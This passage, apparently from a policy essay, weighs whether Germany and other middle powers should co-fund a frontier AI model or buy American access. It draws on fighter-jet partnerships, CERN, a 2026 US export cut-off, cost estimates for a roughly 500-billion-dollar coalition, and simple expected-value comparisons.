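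The German newspaper Handelsblatt reports a suspicion that the three partners want Germany mainly for its money (UA.News' *Pistorius cautious about Germany joining GCAP*). Britain's defence budget is under pressure, and a fourth partner would share the costs. But the current members have good reasons to limit what a newcomer can change. Mediafax's *Marea Britanie deschide ușa Germaniei pentru participarea la dezvoltarea unui avion* explains that Japan insists on the 2035 deadline because it has to replace older fighters and is worried about China. The three countries also spent years negotiating their contracts. Britain may also remember that Germany used its position in an earlier joint fighter, the Eurofighter, to block a sale to Saudi Arabia until January 2024.

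As of early December 2026, Germany had not decided whether to join the GCAP fighter jet program. On 30 November, Merz called GCAP one of two alternatives (Yeni Şafak's *Merz says Germany, Italy will discuss sixth-generation fighter jet program* (2026)). A separate European project led by Airbus is another possible option. Pistorius expects a decision by the end of March 2027.

### Why states pay without control

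Poland, Finland, Switzerland, Germany and Canada all chose the F-35 between 2020 and 2023, after seeing what happened to Turkey, although none of them got full control of its software. Some buyers have since had doubts. In March 2025 Canada ordered a review of its purchase during a dispute with the Trump administration. But Germany has started to receive its aircraft.

The hold-up theory can account for these purchases. A buyer keeps the aircraft on its own territory and could fly them for some time without American spare parts and updates. A careful ally might also put its risk of a cut-off at 5 per cent, far below the 37.5 per cent at which C, with no fallback, would refuse to join. The other fighters on offer were also less stealthy.

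That flexibility is also a weakness of the theory. It fits either decision, because one can assume that a state thought the risk was low if it joined and high if it refused. Nobody measured those beliefs in any of these cases. The cases are also few, and people remember them partly because they ended badly. They can show that hold-up happens, but not how many projects it has prevented.

CERN looks like stronger evidence against the theory. Its 25 member states together contribute more than a billion Swiss francs a year, and its results are open to countries that pay nothing. But because the results are open, members can't be threatened with losing access to them. Members mainly pay for their scientists' role in the experiments and for the chance to win contracts for their companies. Those that have left or threatened to leave have usually done so because of cost. Spain left in 1969 and returned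 in 1983, and in 2009 Austria announced that it would leave, then changed its mind within weeks.

A, B and C could expect similar loyalty if they planned to publish their model and each paid a small part of its cost. They could expect much less if they kept the model secret, because the operator could then withhold something valuable. The price also matters, because a state can afford to be generous with a few hundred million euros, but a frontier model may cost far more.

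### Allied reactions to the June cut-off

The risk of a cut-off was theoretical until the American export order of June 2026. On 2 June, Anthropic had opened access to Mythos 5 to organisations including NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The order ended that access ten days later, according to Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey in *Access is Not Safety*.

Governments reacted in different ways, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. Within a week, more than 100 American and allied cybersecurity experts signed an open letter asking Washington to lift the restrictions. France's domestic intelligence agency announced in June that it would replace the American company Palantir's data-analysis software with a French product, and its German counterpart made a similar change. These decisions fit a wider European effort to rely less on American technology, but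 they did not concern frontier models. The German Marshall Fund suggests a transatlantic working group to settle disputes over AI exports before they lead to another cut-off.

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey go much further, proposing that medium-sized economies train frontier models together, starting with a small group of countries that share the costs, access and main decisions. Members would be guaranteed access to the models and have a say in how the project trained them. Britain also had a guarantee in 1944, so the value of this one depends on what a member could do if the others broke it.

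Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey's proposal may offer a practical answer. They want data centres in several countries to work on the same training run, which would let members pool their chips. In many such methods, each site has a full copy of the model and regularly exchanges updates with the others. Every host would then have the weights when training ended, without waiting for the operator to send them. However, they acknowledge that nobody has demonstrated the newer techniques at the scale of the largest frontier models, and that Europe has only about a tenth as much AI computing power in operation as the United States. Keeping several full copies would also create the security problems of shared custody.

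### A coalition model for 500 billion dollars

In *The Moonshot*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of what a coalition would have to pay, roughly 500 billion dollars over four years. He warns that his figures could be far off but thinks they are of the right order of magnitude.

| Item | Cost (billion dollars) |
|---|---|
| About three million advanced chips and the data centres for them | 275–300 |
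| Rented and repurposed computers until those are ready | 25 |
| Buying existing AI companies in member countries | 25 |
| Staff, including pay packages to attract researchers from American companies | 65 |
| Payments to voters and industries that might oppose the project | 80 |
| Energy and the electricity grid | 13 |
| Foreign AI agents for the first 18 months | 3 |

These items total 486 to 511 billion dollars. If C paid 20 per cent of a 500-billion-dollar project, its share would be 100 billion.

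Leicht's initial coalition would consist of the EU, Canada and Australia. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend heavily on good relations with the United States. He also worries that members would leave, because Washington could offer one of them large investments in data centres and exemption from its export controls, an offer that might be hard to refuse.

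Leicht proposes that members commit most of the money, staff and infrastructure in advance, so that a state can't take them back if it leaves. Members would own the resulting company but could not withdraw their equity early. This would help keep the coalition together, but it would worsen the hold-up problem for a small partner such as C, which would have less influence if the others treated it badly because it could no longer threaten to take its money elsewhere. Leicht would spread the project over several countries, partly to limit the risk from any single one, but his plan does not specify who would hold the weights. A state that accepts this lock-in should ask for its own copy of the weights in return.

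Germany would probably be one of the largest funders of any European version, so it could make joint custody of the weights a condition of paying. It should settle this before it signs, as Britain tried to do with the F-35. For example, it could ask for a sealed copy on German territory and an equal share of the key, and pay each instalment only after a new checkpoint has arrived and passed a test. Its partners would probably accept that more easily than a German veto over how they use the model, especially if they remember the Eurofighter sale.

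The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, objects that Leicht's all-or-nothing approach overlooks a smaller project that allies could try first, to test each other's reliability while they had less to lose. Leicht argues against half measures in general. He says a model behind the frontier would not solve the problem, because a state that fears losing access to the best American models needs something equally good. He also doubts that his own project will happen, because governments would have to stake their finances on a technical bet that they still consider speculative.

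### Is it cheaper to negotiate access?

A state that can't rely on the United States could still buy American models and try to make losing access less likely. In *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe*, Grimm and a co-author argue that becoming a major customer would help, because American companies would then lobby against restrictions that cost them sales. They cite Nvidia's lobbying for permission to sell chips to China. They also doubt that European governments could catch up, because Meta was still behind the leaders even though it was due to spend about 125 billion dollars on chips in 2026, more than Germany spends on defence. Quaero, an earlier Franco-German attempt to build a rival to Google, split after the two countries disagreed, and both successor projects had ended by 2013.

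In *Europe's AI Strategy*, Sigl-Glöckner, Görlich and Marx (2026) calculate how much American developers need foreign customers. They assume that the developers earn their money from office workers or their employers. To make the return their investors expect, the developers would need about 800 dollars a month from each of 220 million office workers in the United States and allied industrial countries. If they could sell only to the 70 million in the United States, they would need 2,400 dollars a month from each. Sigl-Glöckner and colleagues consider that implausible, though they stress that the calculation involves many assumptions.

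These figures show why companies would oppose a long cut-off, but not that the American government would listen to them. The June order hurt American customers too. Sigl-Glöckner and colleagues, writing while that order was in force, expected the United States to restrict only the most capable models, and only until open models caught up. They say that few businesses need the most capable models, but concede that cybersecurity and research do.

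In the earlier example, suppose C can buy access to an American model for 2 instead of paying 10 for a joint one, and that either is worth 16 to it. Buying gives C an expected gain of 14 − 16p, where p is the risk of losing access for good before it gets any benefit. The joint model gives it a gain of at most 6, even if its partners never cut it off. Buying is therefore better as long as p is below 50 per cent.

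That result changes if C comes to depend on the model. If an abrupt cut-off did another 24 in damage because hospitals and ministries had reorganised their work around the model, buying would beat a perfectly reliable joint model only if p were below 20 per cent. The joint model also has to be as good as the American one and arrive on time, which Grimm doubts and Leicht considers very hard. The June order, by contrast, interrupted access for about 5 per cent of a year.

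Buyers can also try to reduce p through leverage of their own. Winter-Levy and two colleagues (2026) find in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* that controlling an essential part of the AI supply chain is valuable in almost every future they consider. Sigl-Glöckner and colleagues would base this leverage on ASML, whose machines chipmakers need to make the most advanced chips. Leicht would use the same leverage to protect a joint project from American pressure, so the two strategies compete for leverage as well as money.

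Leverage also requires allies to act together. Grimm warns that eastern European states might yield to American pressure because they rely on American troops to deter Russia, and that including them in decisions could weaken Europe's position. ASML depends on American suppliers, and Sigl-Glöckner and colleagues note that the United States used its influence as early as 2019 to keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China.
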